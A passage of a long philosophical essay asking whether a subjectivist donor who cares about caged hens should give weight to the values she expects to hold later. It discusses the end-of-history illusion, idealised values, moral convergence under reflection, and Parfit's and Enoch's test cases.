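The donor is predicting how she herself will change, and people may be bad at such predictions. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked some of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 to describe their personality, values or tastes ten years earlier, and others to predict them ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. Thirty-year-olds, for example, expected to change less by forty than forty-year-olds said they had changed since thirty. The researchers concluded that people tend to think they have only recently become the person they will be for the rest of their lives.

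One objection is that the older people may have misremembered how much they changed. People like to believe they have grown, and may exaggerate how different they used to be. For personality, Quoidbach and his colleagues checked their results against a separate study that had measured the same people about ten years apart, and the real changes were closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted. They had no such check for values. Surveys that repeat the same questions find little lasting change in people's opinions, so faulty memory may explain more of the gap between remembered and predicted change for values than for personality.

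Another objection is about what counts as a prediction of no change. Suppose someone scores 6 for concern about animals and thinks he is equally likely to score 8 or 4 in ten years. If a researcher asks him to fill in the questionnaire as his future self, his best single guess is 6. Ten years later, he will report a change of two points. He seems to have suffered from the illusion, but he knew all along that he would change and simply didn't know in which direction. (The reflection principle allows for this combination too.)

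The donor expects her values to move a long way in one direction. Even if most people underestimate how much they will change, she may be overestimating it. She put the chance that she would want to cut her giving to animals by more than half at four in five. Judging by the surveys, that seems too high, unless the friends she has watched resemble her more than the people surveyed do. To judge that, she would need to count the friends who still care about hens as well as those who stopped, and she probably remembers those who stopped more easily.

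### Which average?

Even if the donor could predict her values exactly, she would need to know the average to tell whether she was approaching it. Suppose ten people each say how much of a £10,000 gift should go to farm animals. Seven say £0, two say £1,000 and one says £9,000. The mean is £1,100, while the median and the most common answer are both £0. Someone who thought £1,100 was right would match the mean but favour animals more than nine of the ten people do.

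An average is harder to define when an outlook includes several opinions. Suppose a third of people think that hens suffer in cages and that their suffering matters. Another third think that hens suffer but that it doesn't matter, and the rest think that hens don't suffer but that it would matter if they did. Two-thirds of people then believe that hens suffer, and two-thirds believe that suffering in hens matters, but only one-third believe both and so have a reason to object to cages. If "average human morality" means the majority view on each question, it can be a combination of opinions that hardly anyone holds.

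The donor also has to choose a population. Among animal campaigners the average score might be 8, and if she is a typical campaigner, with the same correlation of 0.7, her expected score at sixty is

8 + 0.7 × (9 − 8) = 8.7.

Compared with the general population, it was 7.2. The formula does not determine which group she should use. The better group is the one that gives more accurate predictions for people like her, and that depends on why she cares about hens. She may resemble other campaigners if she has always been unusually tender-hearted, but the general population may be the better guide if she picked up the concern from a flatmate who has since moved away.

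There is little sign that values are converging across the whole world, which is the scale suggested by the forum author's reference to *human* morality. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that national values had diverged, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries had moved away from much of the rest of the world. The belief that children should learn obedience, for example, became less common in Australia and more common in Pakistan. Neighbouring countries, however, had become more alike.

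When countries diverge, their people can all move away from the global average. If two countries of equal size move from mean scores of 2 and 4 to 1 and 5, the global mean stays at 3, but both countries end up further from it. A person whose values move toward her neighbours' may therefore be moving away from the global average. However, these figures are for countries and don't track individuals over time. A country's values can change without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different values replace them. If Kiley and Vaisey are right about settled dispositions, much of the divergence probably happened this way.

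Nearly all societies may still share some moral rules. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases where they found a judgement, the society considered the behaviour good.

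Curry and his colleagues were looking for judgements about cooperation, so unsurprisingly they found a morality of cooperation. Societies that all approve of helping relatives and returning favours may still disagree about which comes first when a person cannot do both. The donor already accepts most of these rules, and accepting them more fully would not help her decide what to think about hens, because hens are not people's relatives and cannot return favours. The shared rules therefore give her no average to move toward on the question where she differs most from other people.

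## Would careful reflection lead people to a common morality?

Few people who answer surveys about their values will ever spend a month thinking through a moral question such as how to treat hens. They might still come to agree if they knew the facts and thought hard for long enough. If so, a subjectivist who goes by idealised values would have reason to expect a common morality, even if nobody ever did that thinking.

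### What could a subjectivist be wrong about?

Subjectivists who base value on people's present attitudes leave little room for moral mistakes, but those who base it on idealised attitudes leave more. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, defines idealising subjectivism as the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would have favourable attitudes toward it after some process of idealisation, such as learning the relevant facts or thinking them over calmly. A realist might agree that all fully informed people would value kindness, but would add that they had discovered its value. An idealising subjectivist thinks kindness is valuable because these people would value it, and valuable only for them.

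Carlsmith gives examples of people who seem to be making mistakes of this kind. One man wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing it is a robot with no feelings. A woman is passionate about a cause, but would drop it if she realised she was only trying to impress a friend. Another man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity instead if he vividly imagined the lives it would save.

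Only the man with the robot is wrong about how to get what he wants. The man with the piano already knows what the charity does. To say that he is making a mistake, we have to decide that what he wants when he pictures the children counts for more than what he wants when he pictures the piano. Carlsmith suspects that idealising subjectivism appeals to people partly because they think of cases like the robot, when it is mostly needed for cases like the piano.

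The donor could be making either kind of mistake. Hens may feel less than she thinks, or she may be trying to please the campaigners she has dinner with.

### A house by a lake

Lukas Gloor tries to describe what careful reflection would involve in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last of his nine posts on moral anti-realism. He distinguishes the environment a person reflects in from the strategy they follow.

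His own favourite environment is a comfortable place to think, perhaps a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that knows every school of philosophy and tries not to push its own values. Visitors can talk to simulations of dead philosophers or live for a while as someone of another sex or social class. They can also send copies of themselves down different intellectual paths and read the copies' reports, to learn, for example, what they would value if they had read Parfit after a blog about rationality instead of before it. Visitors can stay as long as they like, but they must eventually give the adviser a precise statement of their values, which is then taken as their idealised values.

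People with a conservative strategy start with convictions and guard them. Those with an open-minded strategy try to learn as much as they can without favouring any view, and put off forming convictions. Most people would do some of each. The donor might treat it as settled that an animal's suffering matters, while keeping an open mind about whether it is better for a happy hen to exist than for no hen to exist.

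Gloor thinks neither strategy is best for everyone, though the open-minded one may seem obviously better. Even the most open-minded visitor has to make decisions before learning much, such as whether to go alone, what to read first and whether to let the adviser enhance their intelligence. If the donor can trust her judgement on these strange questions, it is hard to see why she should distrust it about hens, which she has thought about for years.

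The visit could also go wrong. She might try some simulated pleasures and forget for centuries why she came. Some arguments might persuade her only because they exploit a quirk of the human mind. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people who taste it give up all their other values to get more, and feel as if they have been convinced of something. The pause in the outside world could also distort her values. Gloor points out that people often commit to a cause out of desperation over how much remains to be done, and she may not feel that desperation when no hen suffers while she thinks.

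One reader replied that they were too confused about consciousness and other matters to form moral convictions safely, and asked what would stop them from changing their mind when they heard a good argument. Gloor answered that having a conviction means little more than being very confident that you won't change your mind, and that people can occasionally be wrong about this. By that standard the donor has no conviction about hens, since she expects to care less at sixty. But Gloor adds that people with convictions worry particularly about losing them for reasons they would not endorse. The donor may be confident that her concern would survive reflection at the house by the lake, yet doubt that it will survive twenty years of fatigue and new friends.

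### When reflection ends in different places

Suppose the donor could go through the whole process a hundred times, with small differences in what she read first and whom she talked to. In 60 runs she ends up wanting £9,500 of her £10,000 to go to farm animals, and in the other 40 she wants only £2,000 to go to them. The average is

0.6 × £9,500 + 0.4 × £2,000 = £6,500,

though she never once arrives at that figure.

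She might conclude that there is a 60% chance that her idealised values favour £9,500. That would make sense if one of the two answers were really hers and reflection were an unreliable way of finding it. But perhaps nothing else about her settles which answer is hers, and then she has nothing to be 60% sure of. Gloor would say that her values are under-defined, meaning that even someone who knew everything about her could not identify a single set of values as hers. She could still split the money at £6,500, but her reason would be that she was undecided, not that she might be mistaken.

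Gloor thinks this often happens with ideas like "doing good impartially", which he compares to athletic fitness. Marathon runners and sprinters are both very fit, and an athlete can devote herself to one kind of running without thinking that everyone else should. Similarly, he thinks people can have firm moral convictions without expecting other well-informed people to share them. As an anti-realist, he therefore thinks that other people's having different moral intuitions is a bad reason to distrust one's own. If he is right, the donor should not become less confident merely because most people care little about hens.

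He is just as critical of people who stop reflecting because they think anti-realism leaves them nothing to get wrong. In his view, people partly discover their idealised values and partly create them, and anyone with an incomplete grasp of the options should keep an open mind.

Nobody can test where careful reflection would lead people, so the evidence that values are under-defined is indirect. Gloor notes that people's ethical views cluster by place and vary with what they read first. This suggests the order of learning matters, but these people are far from finished reflecting, and their views might still converge.

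### Whose reflection counts?

Gloor lets each visitor decide how to reflect. Carlsmith doubts that anything could make one way of reflecting the right one. He imagines a robot programmed to make paperclips. Engineers could make it cleverer and better informed, then check that its goal hadn't changed. Nobody can do this for the donor, because she has no line of code to check and her idealised values are whatever the process produces. So we need a way to tell good reflection from brainwashing without already knowing which values it should produce.

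Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist who has not read it may consider it brainwashing, but after reading it will think it helped them see the truth. It is unclear whether an idealised altruist would have read the book.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a process. The first is to pick one for everybody, most promisingly giving people full information. But someone who knew everything would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with flowing patterns of light and cannot explain why. This being tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith does not know whether to believe him. He also doubts that more facts would help with the hardest choices. If the donor cannot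 decide how to weigh hens against patients with what she knows now, she may have the same difficulty when she knows everything.

The second way is to use whatever process the person already favours. But people often have conflicting ideas about how to reflect. It is also odd to let the donor's views about method override her views about hens, since she might reasonably doubt a method that implied she should stop caring about them.

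The third is to use the process she would favour if she were idealised. This is circular, and far too many processes would pass the test. Someone who had been brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, since it made them care about paperclips.

A reader suggested proceeding by small steps, with each improved self approving the next. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable way to find someone to defer to, but the reader admitted it becomes less useful once the most obvious problems are fixed. Small steps can also add up to a large change in values. For example, the donor could lose her concern for hens through a series of changes, each of which she approved of at the time.

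Carlsmith concludes that no idealised self has authority over a person unless the person grants it. A friend of his was upset that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, and Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to listen to it. He prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers, whose advice may still be very good, especially when they agree. Hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, so he thinks doing either would be a real mistake for him.

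On this view, the donor should listen to a better-informed version of herself only because she already trusts well-informed people, which is close to deciding by her present values. The forum author could also use this view to answer the commenter who asked whether they took account of their idealised self, by saying that they had never given that self any authority.

But people turned to idealised values because they wanted an account of morality that allows for moral mistakes. If the donor can dismiss her idealised self whenever she dislikes its advice, it is hard to see how that advice could ever prove her wrong. Carlsmith accepts that some of these choices would be infallible in a sense, because they create a standard rather than try to meet one. He hopes to explain why they would still not be arbitrary, but admits he has not worked out how.

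### Would everyone end up in the same place?

Even if the donor's own reflection always led to the same values, other people's might lead to different ones. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people would come to agree about what makes the future good, supposing that no catastrophe prevents them from acting on it. The essay is about the very long run, but most of its arguments also apply to a single lifetime of reflection.

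"WAM-convergence" is convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational. It is widespread if it includes most people with power, accurate if they arrive at the right view, and motivational if they care enough to act on it. Motivational convergence also requires that they want to do whatever is best, even if it differs from what they had supposed. Someone who only wants to help the poor, and happens to think that this is best, does not have this motivation.

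A subjectivist may wonder what "accurate" could mean here. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, I can count other people's values as accurate only if they match my present preferences. Since people want different things, not everyone can be right by everyone else's standards. On a more sophisticated kind, other people's values would have to match my idealised values, the ones I would hold after careful reflection. Whether everyone could be right then depends on whether such reflection would lead different people to the same values.

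MacAskill and Moorhouse think careful reflection is unlikely to lead people to a common morality. People today agree about a lot, and almost everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for nearly any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support a new vaccine. They would disagree if technology allowed them to design the best possible life. The first might choose endless bliss without any particular wishes, which the second might consider hardly a life at all.

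People also have reasons to conform. Polygamy was part of Mormon life until 1890, when the president of the church announced a revelation against it after heavy pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. If much of today's moral agreement came from such pressure, it is weak evidence of what people would think if they were free to make up their own minds.

The essay's third point is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who start from the same spot must still be near each other after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. *Convergence and Compromise*, by the same authors, models reflection in a footnote as a random walk, in which a person's expected distance from the start grows with the square root of time and the expected distance between two people is √2 times as large. If a typical year of reflection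 moves a person by one unit, after a hundred years two people will typically be 10 units from where they began and about 14 from each other.

This assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. Suppose that each year they also drift a tenth of the way back toward some common view. Their typical distance from it then levels off at

1 ÷ √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 units,

and the typical distance between them at about 3.2, however long they walk. The model makes it vivid how far apart people could end up, but it cannot tell us whether there is a pull.

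MacAskill and Moorhouse give another argument, meant to work whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct morality may well strike people as alien. If moral beliefs always motivate those who hold them, people may avoid learning what they ought to do. If moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, people may learn the truth and ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask us to imagine buying a birthday present for a partner while suspecting that, after countless years of reflection, we could no longer justify putting our partner's interests before a stranger's. Most people would still buy the present.

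If realism is false, there is no single correct way to idealise a person, and a subjectivist who thought there was would be implicitly relying on objective standards. People will therefore reflect in different ways and from different starting points. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, would still have to agree on which experiences are best, from an enormous range that nobody has yet had. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people independently picking the same needle out of a haystack.

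These are good reasons to doubt that people would agree about everything, but the donor needs much less agreement than MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a future almost as good as it could be, and they think small disagreements might lose most of its value. If everyone who reflected came to think that hens should not live in cages, their remaining disagreements about the best possible kind of bliss would make no difference to her gift.

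### Reasons to expect more agreement

Even if there is no single correct way to reflect, people might use quite different methods and still reach similar conclusions because they have similar minds. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, loves their children and wants to be treated fairly. People who live together also have to find rules they can all accept.

Some people who commented on drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* suggested another reason people might come to agree. They expected that after reflection they would want other people, especially people like them, to get what those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would make convergence more likely, but doubt that such wishes would last through so much change. They compare the hope to that of a six-year-old who is sure that she and her classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison is more persuasive for people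 who have transformed themselves with advanced technology than for two neighbours who spend a few more years reading and talking.

Many disagreements that look moral are also about facts. Two people may disagree about legal euthanasia only because one thinks it would lead doctors to pressure old people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to clear up many such disputes, along with mistakes in reasoning that people can recognise once someone points them out. They doubt this will be enough to bring people to a common morality, because people may start from different values and because many will ask their advisers only how to get what they already want.

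Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that moral debate has historically tended to end in agreement, and that this is evidence for realism. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned working draft, quotes him as having some confidence that fully rational people's desires would converge. According to the same draft, David Sobel thinks convergence unlikely but still accepts a subjectivist theory based on idealised attitudes. So philosophers who rely on idealisation disagree about whether it would produce convergence.

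Moral views have certainly converged to some extent. Few people now defend slavery, and most dictators hold elections of some sort to look democratic. But *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, a paper about Smith's argument, considers explanations of such agreement that do not rely on objective moral facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three of their own. Liberal values may have spread because of which countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. They may instead have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade when the economy changes. Or countries that trade with each other may find it convenient to have similar morals.

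These explanations may well be true, and they make past agreement weaker evidence of moral truth. But reflection may still have played a part, since people can be pushed into a new opinion and later find good reasons for it.

One can also expect convergence without being a realist. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* treats convergence as an empirical question on which people with opposite theories could agree. Some anti-realists might expect all humans to reach the same ideals after a certain kind of reflection, and some realists might think most people will never find the moral truth. A subjectivist therefore cannot rule out a common morality just by denying that there are moral facts.

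In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) builds on the work of MacAskill and Moorhouse. The author thinks that AIs willing to revise their values in response to moral argument should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. If moral facts exist, such AIs would be more likely than people to find them. If there are none, the AIs should look for a compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection.

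Bentham's Bulldog supposes, for illustration, that 50% of people would come to think that a population is better the more total wellbeing it contains, 20% would count an extra life as an improvement only if it was above some threshold of happiness, and 30% would hold some version of the view that creating happy people is not in itself a benefit. These figures are invented, but they show that someone can be very hopeful about reflection without expecting everyone to agree. The example also concerns one of the hardest questions in ethics, and people might agree much more about easier ones, such as the use of cages.

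### The average moves too

Even if reflection led everyone to a common morality, that morality could be very different from what most people think today. Counting future values might therefore not move the forum author toward average human morality, as the author predicted it would.

On the earlier scale of concern for farm animals, the average was 3 and the donor scored 9. If everyone would reach 8 after careful reflection, she would come down by one point and the average person would go up by five. Giving weight to her idealised values would then move her slightly closer to today's average, but doing the same would move a vegetarian who scores 6 further from it. If everyone would reach 2 instead, giving weight to their idealised values would move both of them toward the average. The effect on a person depends on whether the common view is above or below their current one, which they cannot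 learn from a survey of current opinion.

Learning the facts could move people in either direction. Suppose 20 out of 100 people want to ban cages and 80 do not. Of the 80, 50 would support a ban if they thought hens suffered in cages, and 30 would not care. If everyone learned that hens do suffer, support would rise from 20 to 70, a majority. If everyone learned that hens feel nothing, the 20 would probably change their minds, and the donor would then agree with most people today.

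Majorities have often changed their minds. In the eighteenth century most Europeans accepted slavery, and nearly all thought women should not vote. Gloor mentions Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher who died in 1832. Bentham opposed slavery, supported equal rights for women, and wrote but did not publish an essay in favour of decriminalising homosexual acts. If he had moved closer to the average opinion of his day, he would have moved away from what most people in Britain think now.

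Some people look for a "future-proof" ethics, one whose decisions will still look good after much more moral progress. They distrust common sense because it once approved of slavery and wife-beating, so they try to derive their views from a few principles that seem unlikely to be prejudices of their time. One version holds that every being who can feel pleasure or pain matters, and that we should weigh benefits and harms consistently, so that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. These principles lead to unusual conclusions, such as that ending factory farming may be more urgent than many causes that feel more important. A donor who followed them might keep giving £9,000 to help farm animals because she expected most people to agree with her eventually.

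The bet is reasonable but risky. Bentham is a famous example because he turned out to agree with us. Reformers who were just as confident, but whose principles led nowhere, are remembered less well. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that the people whose rights he defended could campaign for themselves, which hens cannot do. There were no factory farms in 1900, but people now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals raised in them each year. By the donor's standards, people now treat animals much worse, even though more people may disapprove of cruelty.

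Public opinion about hens might also change for reasons that have little to do with reflection. If a cheap substitute for chicken put the farms out of business, people would no longer need to defend what they ate, and most might soon think cages barbaric. Average opinion would then have moved toward the donor's, as it did toward that of early supporters of gay marriage, but she could not claim that careful thought had proved her right, because people would have changed their minds only once doing so required no sacrifice.

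Reflection could lead people to an average opinion in one special case. If everyone became very rational and knew that everyone else was too, they might follow Elga's rule of giving equal weight to equally reliable opinions, and so all adopt the average. Some people expect this to happen eventually. But the average would be of the opinions people held after reflection, which nobody can find out by asking people today.

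## Is ignoring one's future values only a matter of preference?

The forum author thinks whether to count one's future values is "simply a matter of personal preference". This could mean that no fact independent of the donor's attitudes requires her to count them. It could also mean that nobody, including the donor herself, could ever show that she had reasoned badly in ignoring them. Or it could mean that the choice is arbitrary, so she has no more reason to ignore her future values than to count them.

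Subjectivism by itself establishes only that no independent fact settles whether to give weight to one's future values. A man who wants to be in Leeds by noon but boards a train to London has made a mistake, even though no objective fact requires him to go to Leeds. Or suppose a mother can pull only one child out of a river, and she saves her own. Perhaps no objective fact required that either, but her choice was hardly arbitrary, and she would not agree that she might as well have tossed a coin.

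One reader of *Why I Don't Account for Moral Uncertainty* found subjectivism a relief. If morality is in our minds, they wrote, nobody is obliged to give away almost all their income or devote themselves to people in the far future, and so "I am free." They are free of obligations that come from outside, but if they care about those people as much as the donor cares about hens, they have as much reason to help as before.

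Tomasik, who also rejects realism, writes that doing so has made him more aware of the "ultimate arbitrariness" of moral judgements. He is right that we eventually have no further reasons to give for them. The donor pays for a campaign to get hens out of cages because they suffer there, but she may be unable to say anything more about why their suffering matters. It doesn't follow that her acting on that concern is arbitrary.

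### The careless mountaineer

Philosophers who agree that a person's reasons depend on their attitudes disagree about whether later attitudes count. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (2020) describes a young man who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, cursing his younger self, but at the moment he doesn't care. Does he have any reason to be careful?

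Most subjectivists, including Sharon Street and Bernard Williams, hold what Shemmer calls currentism, the view that reasons ultimately come only from present desires. They would say that the young man has a reason to use a rope only if he now wants something that a fall would spoil. David Sobel disagrees. He defends a "Reason Transfer Principle", on which anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help themselves get it. He compares this with the principle that people should take the necessary means to their ends, which subjectivists have always accepted even though it applies to everyone, whatever they want.

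If Sobel is right, ignoring one's future reasons is a mistake in reasoning, not a matter of preference. Shemmer thinks the argument is circular. Sobel says that people who follow the principle serve their own concerns, but the question was whether their future concerns should count among their concerns now. It isn't enough that the same person will have them, since my birthday in ten years will also be mine and I needn't celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live only to get rich. He doesn't think such a life is illegitimate, but it doesn't attract him, and he doubts that he must start working towards it now.

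(Even if Sobel's principle is sound, it may not affect the donor's gift this year. At sixty she will be unable to change what she gave at forty, so she will have no reason to redirect that money which could transfer back to the present. She will have a reason to support the health charity with whatever she has then. The principle would tell her to leave herself some money, but not to cut her £9,000.)

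Shemmer is not satisfied with currentism either. Many people think they should look after their future health even when they would much rather not, and they regard failing to do so as weakness of will. Currentists can explain some of this. Suppose someone has resolved never to drink more than two glasses of wine when out with friends. During a noisy evening they have good reason not to reconsider the rule, because they would probably reason badly. But suppose they do reconsider it, calmly, and now want a third glass more than they want to stay sober. A currentist seems to have to say that they should drop the rule.

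Shemmer proposes that some policies have "constitutional protection". A parliament cannot override a constitution with an ordinary law, and it needs a special majority to amend one. Similarly, he thinks certain desires give a person no reason to drop a policy, even while they are reconsidering it. He justifies this protection by appealing only to the person's own concerns, which people often misidentify. He expects the right degree of protection to differ from person to person, and he sees no reason why giving future reasons half the weight of present ones is more rational than giving them two-thirds.

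This is close to the forum author's conclusion, but it allows that people can make mistakes. Suppose the donor knows that she gets carried away by causes, so at thirty she resolved to take her older friends' doubts seriously. If she ignores their doubts at forty because she is carried away by her concern for hens, she is breaking the resolution in just the kind of situation she made it for. A subjectivist can criticise her for this without appealing to moral facts.

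### What each theory of ethics implies

Constructivism is another way to give moral claims some authority without supposing that moral facts exist independently of people who make choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, it appeals because it promises to explain how truths about what people ought to do can bind them without depending on their actual judgements. Constructivists think that such truths follow from the point of view of someone who has to decide what to do. Street thinks that what follows depends on what that person already values. Korsgaard (1989) argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that having to decide at all imposes some requirements on everyone.

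| View | When should the donor count her future values? | What mistake could she make by ignoring them? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | When she now cares about doing so | Misjudging what she wants or how to get it |
| Idealising subjectivism | When they are evidence of what she would value after careful reflection | Ignoring a change that would come from learning |
| Street's constructivism | When her present values, taken together, commit her to it | Overlooking what her own values imply |
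| Korsgaard's constructivism | When she needs to in order to act as one agent over time | Treating her later self as a stranger |
| Expressivism | When she approves of whatever would change them | Falling short of standards she admires |
| Realism | When they are evidence of the moral truth, or her later self has a real claim | Getting the moral facts wrong |

Parfit asks whether the metaphysics of personal identity gives him a reason to treat the desires of the later inhabitant of his body as his own. Korsgaard, replying to him, thinks metaphysics is the wrong place to look for such a reason. In her view, people have to regard themselves as unified because they have to make choices. Someone with conflicting desires needs a way of choosing between them that she can regard as hers. *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019) explains that without a self that chooses, a person would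 simply follow her desires rather than deliberate.

If the donor is one agent deciding how to live, the values she will hold at sixty are partly up to her. She could ask what she is willing to commit herself to, rather than just predicting what she will value, as she has so far. She needn't defer to whatever she comes to want, because an agent who chooses between her desires can reject some of them at any age.

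*The Politics of the Self* uses two imaginary cases to explain why people need some unity of this kind. In the first, hermits who never meet and don't care about one another have no need of shared values. In the second, creatures live in a series of very brief stages, each as indifferent to the others as the hermits are to one another. Such creatures would presumably have no use for stable values either. The donor does need stable values, because she cannot run a ten-year campaign if she starts from nothing every morning.

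Expressivists, who hold that moral claims express attitudes, have a particular reason to be careful with the phrase "only a preference". On their view, someone who thinks nobody may criticise the donor for ignoring her future values is expressing tolerance, which is itself a moral attitude. A less tolerant person can disagree without believing in moral facts.

Realism doesn't rule out the forum author's conclusion either. Most moral theories allow people some discretion. A realist could think it is objectively true that the donor may support either charity, and that she may choose whether to consult her future self.

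### Indifference to Tuesdays

Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays is the usual test of whether a consistent way of caring about the future can be irrational. If the man is irrational, some patterns of concern over time are mistakes whatever the person wants, and ignoring one's future values might be one of them.

Street defends the man's coherence in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to a blog post replying to her, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two versions of him. The first version's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges an agonising operation for Tuesday to spare himself a lesser pain later in the week, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. The second version, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent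 to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. She thinks that he no longer seems so irrational when we imagine him vividly. He would be calm, like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals, and would not suffer in the ordinary way.

The blog post objects that Indy does not suffer on Tuesdays, so he has no suffering to be indifferent to. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. To test whether he is indifferent to the day itself, we have to suppose that pain feels the same on Tuesday as on any other day. A machine could then offer Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, after someone has brainwashed him into thinking it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on the real Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the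 intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man first seemed.

That is a good reply to the comparison with the monk, but it ultimately relies on an intuition. According to Shemmer, Street explains such intuitions away. Nearly everyone wants to avoid future agony, so people find it hard to imagine somebody who consistently doesn't, and generalise too readily from their own case. If she is right, that leaves only incoherent people open to this kind of rational criticism, so the forum author would still have to check that ignoring one's future values fits with everything else one cares about.

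One can think Parfit's man irrational without finding fault with the donor. She ignores the values she will hold at sixty because they would lead her to neglect hens, and he has no comparable reason to ignore Tuesdays. She would resemble him if she ignored her values at sixty merely because of the number and counted her values at every other age. Also, he is indifferent to pain that he himself will feel, whereas she is discounting an opinion about what should happen to others.

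### The spinach joke

The forum author compares moral values to a taste for apples. Enoch's *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* uses a joke to test such comparisons. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke is that his only reason to avoid spinach is that he dislikes it, and he would not have that reason if he liked it.

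Nobody laughs at a woman who says, "I'm glad I wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because I would have falsely believed that the earth is the centre of the universe." People also don't laugh at a man who says, "I'm glad I grew up in the late twentieth century, because in the eighteenth I would have accepted slavery and racism, which are wrong." Enoch concludes that people treat morality more like astronomy than like food.

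Enoch has two further tests. The first is what a disagreement feels like. To him, arguing about abortion feels like arguing about the causes of global warming, not like arguing about whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate. The second is what would be true if people's attitudes were different. If everyone wore and admired top hats, top hats would be in fashion. But smoking would still cause cancer if everyone thought it harmless, and Enoch thinks discrimination against women would still be wrong if everyone approved of it.

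The donor's concern for hens passes the spinach test. People would laugh if she said she dreaded turning sixty because she would like olives by then, and olives are horrible, but not if she said she dreaded it because she would stop paying for the campaign and the hens would stay in their cages.

This is evidence against the comparison with apples, but not against ignoring future values. The man who is glad he missed the eighteenth century judges it by his current views, without averaging in the ones he would have held then. The donor does the same when she dreads turning sixty. People who don't find these remarks funny are already roughly following the present-values view.

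The test may also detect desires that people want fulfilled even if they stop having them, rather than objective values. A father might say that he is glad he loves his daughter, because otherwise he would neglect her and she would be miserable. That isn't funny either, but it hardly shows that an objective fact requires him to love her. He wants her to be happy whether or not he goes on wanting it, just as Parfit wants Venice to survive. Subjectivists can similarly condemn eighteenth-century racism by their own present attitudes. They have more trouble explaining how moral arguments feel to the people having them. If "wrong" means "wrong by my standards", two people arguing about abortion could both be right, but they usually feel that they can't both be.

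Enoch admits that his tests show only that moral talk aspires to objectivity. Many religious people would see nothing funny in a version of the joke about their own faith, but that wouldn't make their religion true. So the forum author could accept Enoch's results and say that the aspiration fails, though this would be closer to error theory than to subjectivism.

Enoch makes another argument in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather play tennis and the other would rather go to the cinema. Neither should insist on getting their way, and they should choose fairly, for instance by tossing a coin. But if one of them wants to do something the other thinks seriously wrong, the other may stand firm. So if the donor and her older self merely have different preferences, she might have to compromise, and treating morality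 as a preference would then be a reason to count her future values. A subjectivist can answer that how firmly people should stand depends on how much they care, and that the donor cares far more about hens than anyone cares about tennis. But then her values differ from ordinary preferences in a way that matters to the argument.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The forum author predicts that counting future values would move them towards average human morality, and continues, "So, it seems to be simply a matter of personal preference." The same reasoning looks odd outside ethics. Suppose a doctor thinks a popular drug is useless but expects to agree with her colleagues in ten years that it works. Whether she should take this into account depends on why she expects to change her mind, since she might expect new trial results or only expect to get tired of arguing. Nobody would call it a matter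 of taste.

The author doesn't need the prediction. Subjectivism would have left them just as free to ignore the change if they had expected to become more eccentric with age. The direction in which someone's values will change is no evidence of whether they may ignore the change, so it is more useful to know why their values will change.

The donor's values might change because she gains better reasons. She might learn that farmers seldom keep the promises they make to campaigners, or hear an argument about animal minds that she cannot answer. The facts about farmers matter even on simple subjectivism, since she wants her money to help hens. Whether the argument matters depends on whether she goes by her present attitudes or her idealised ones.

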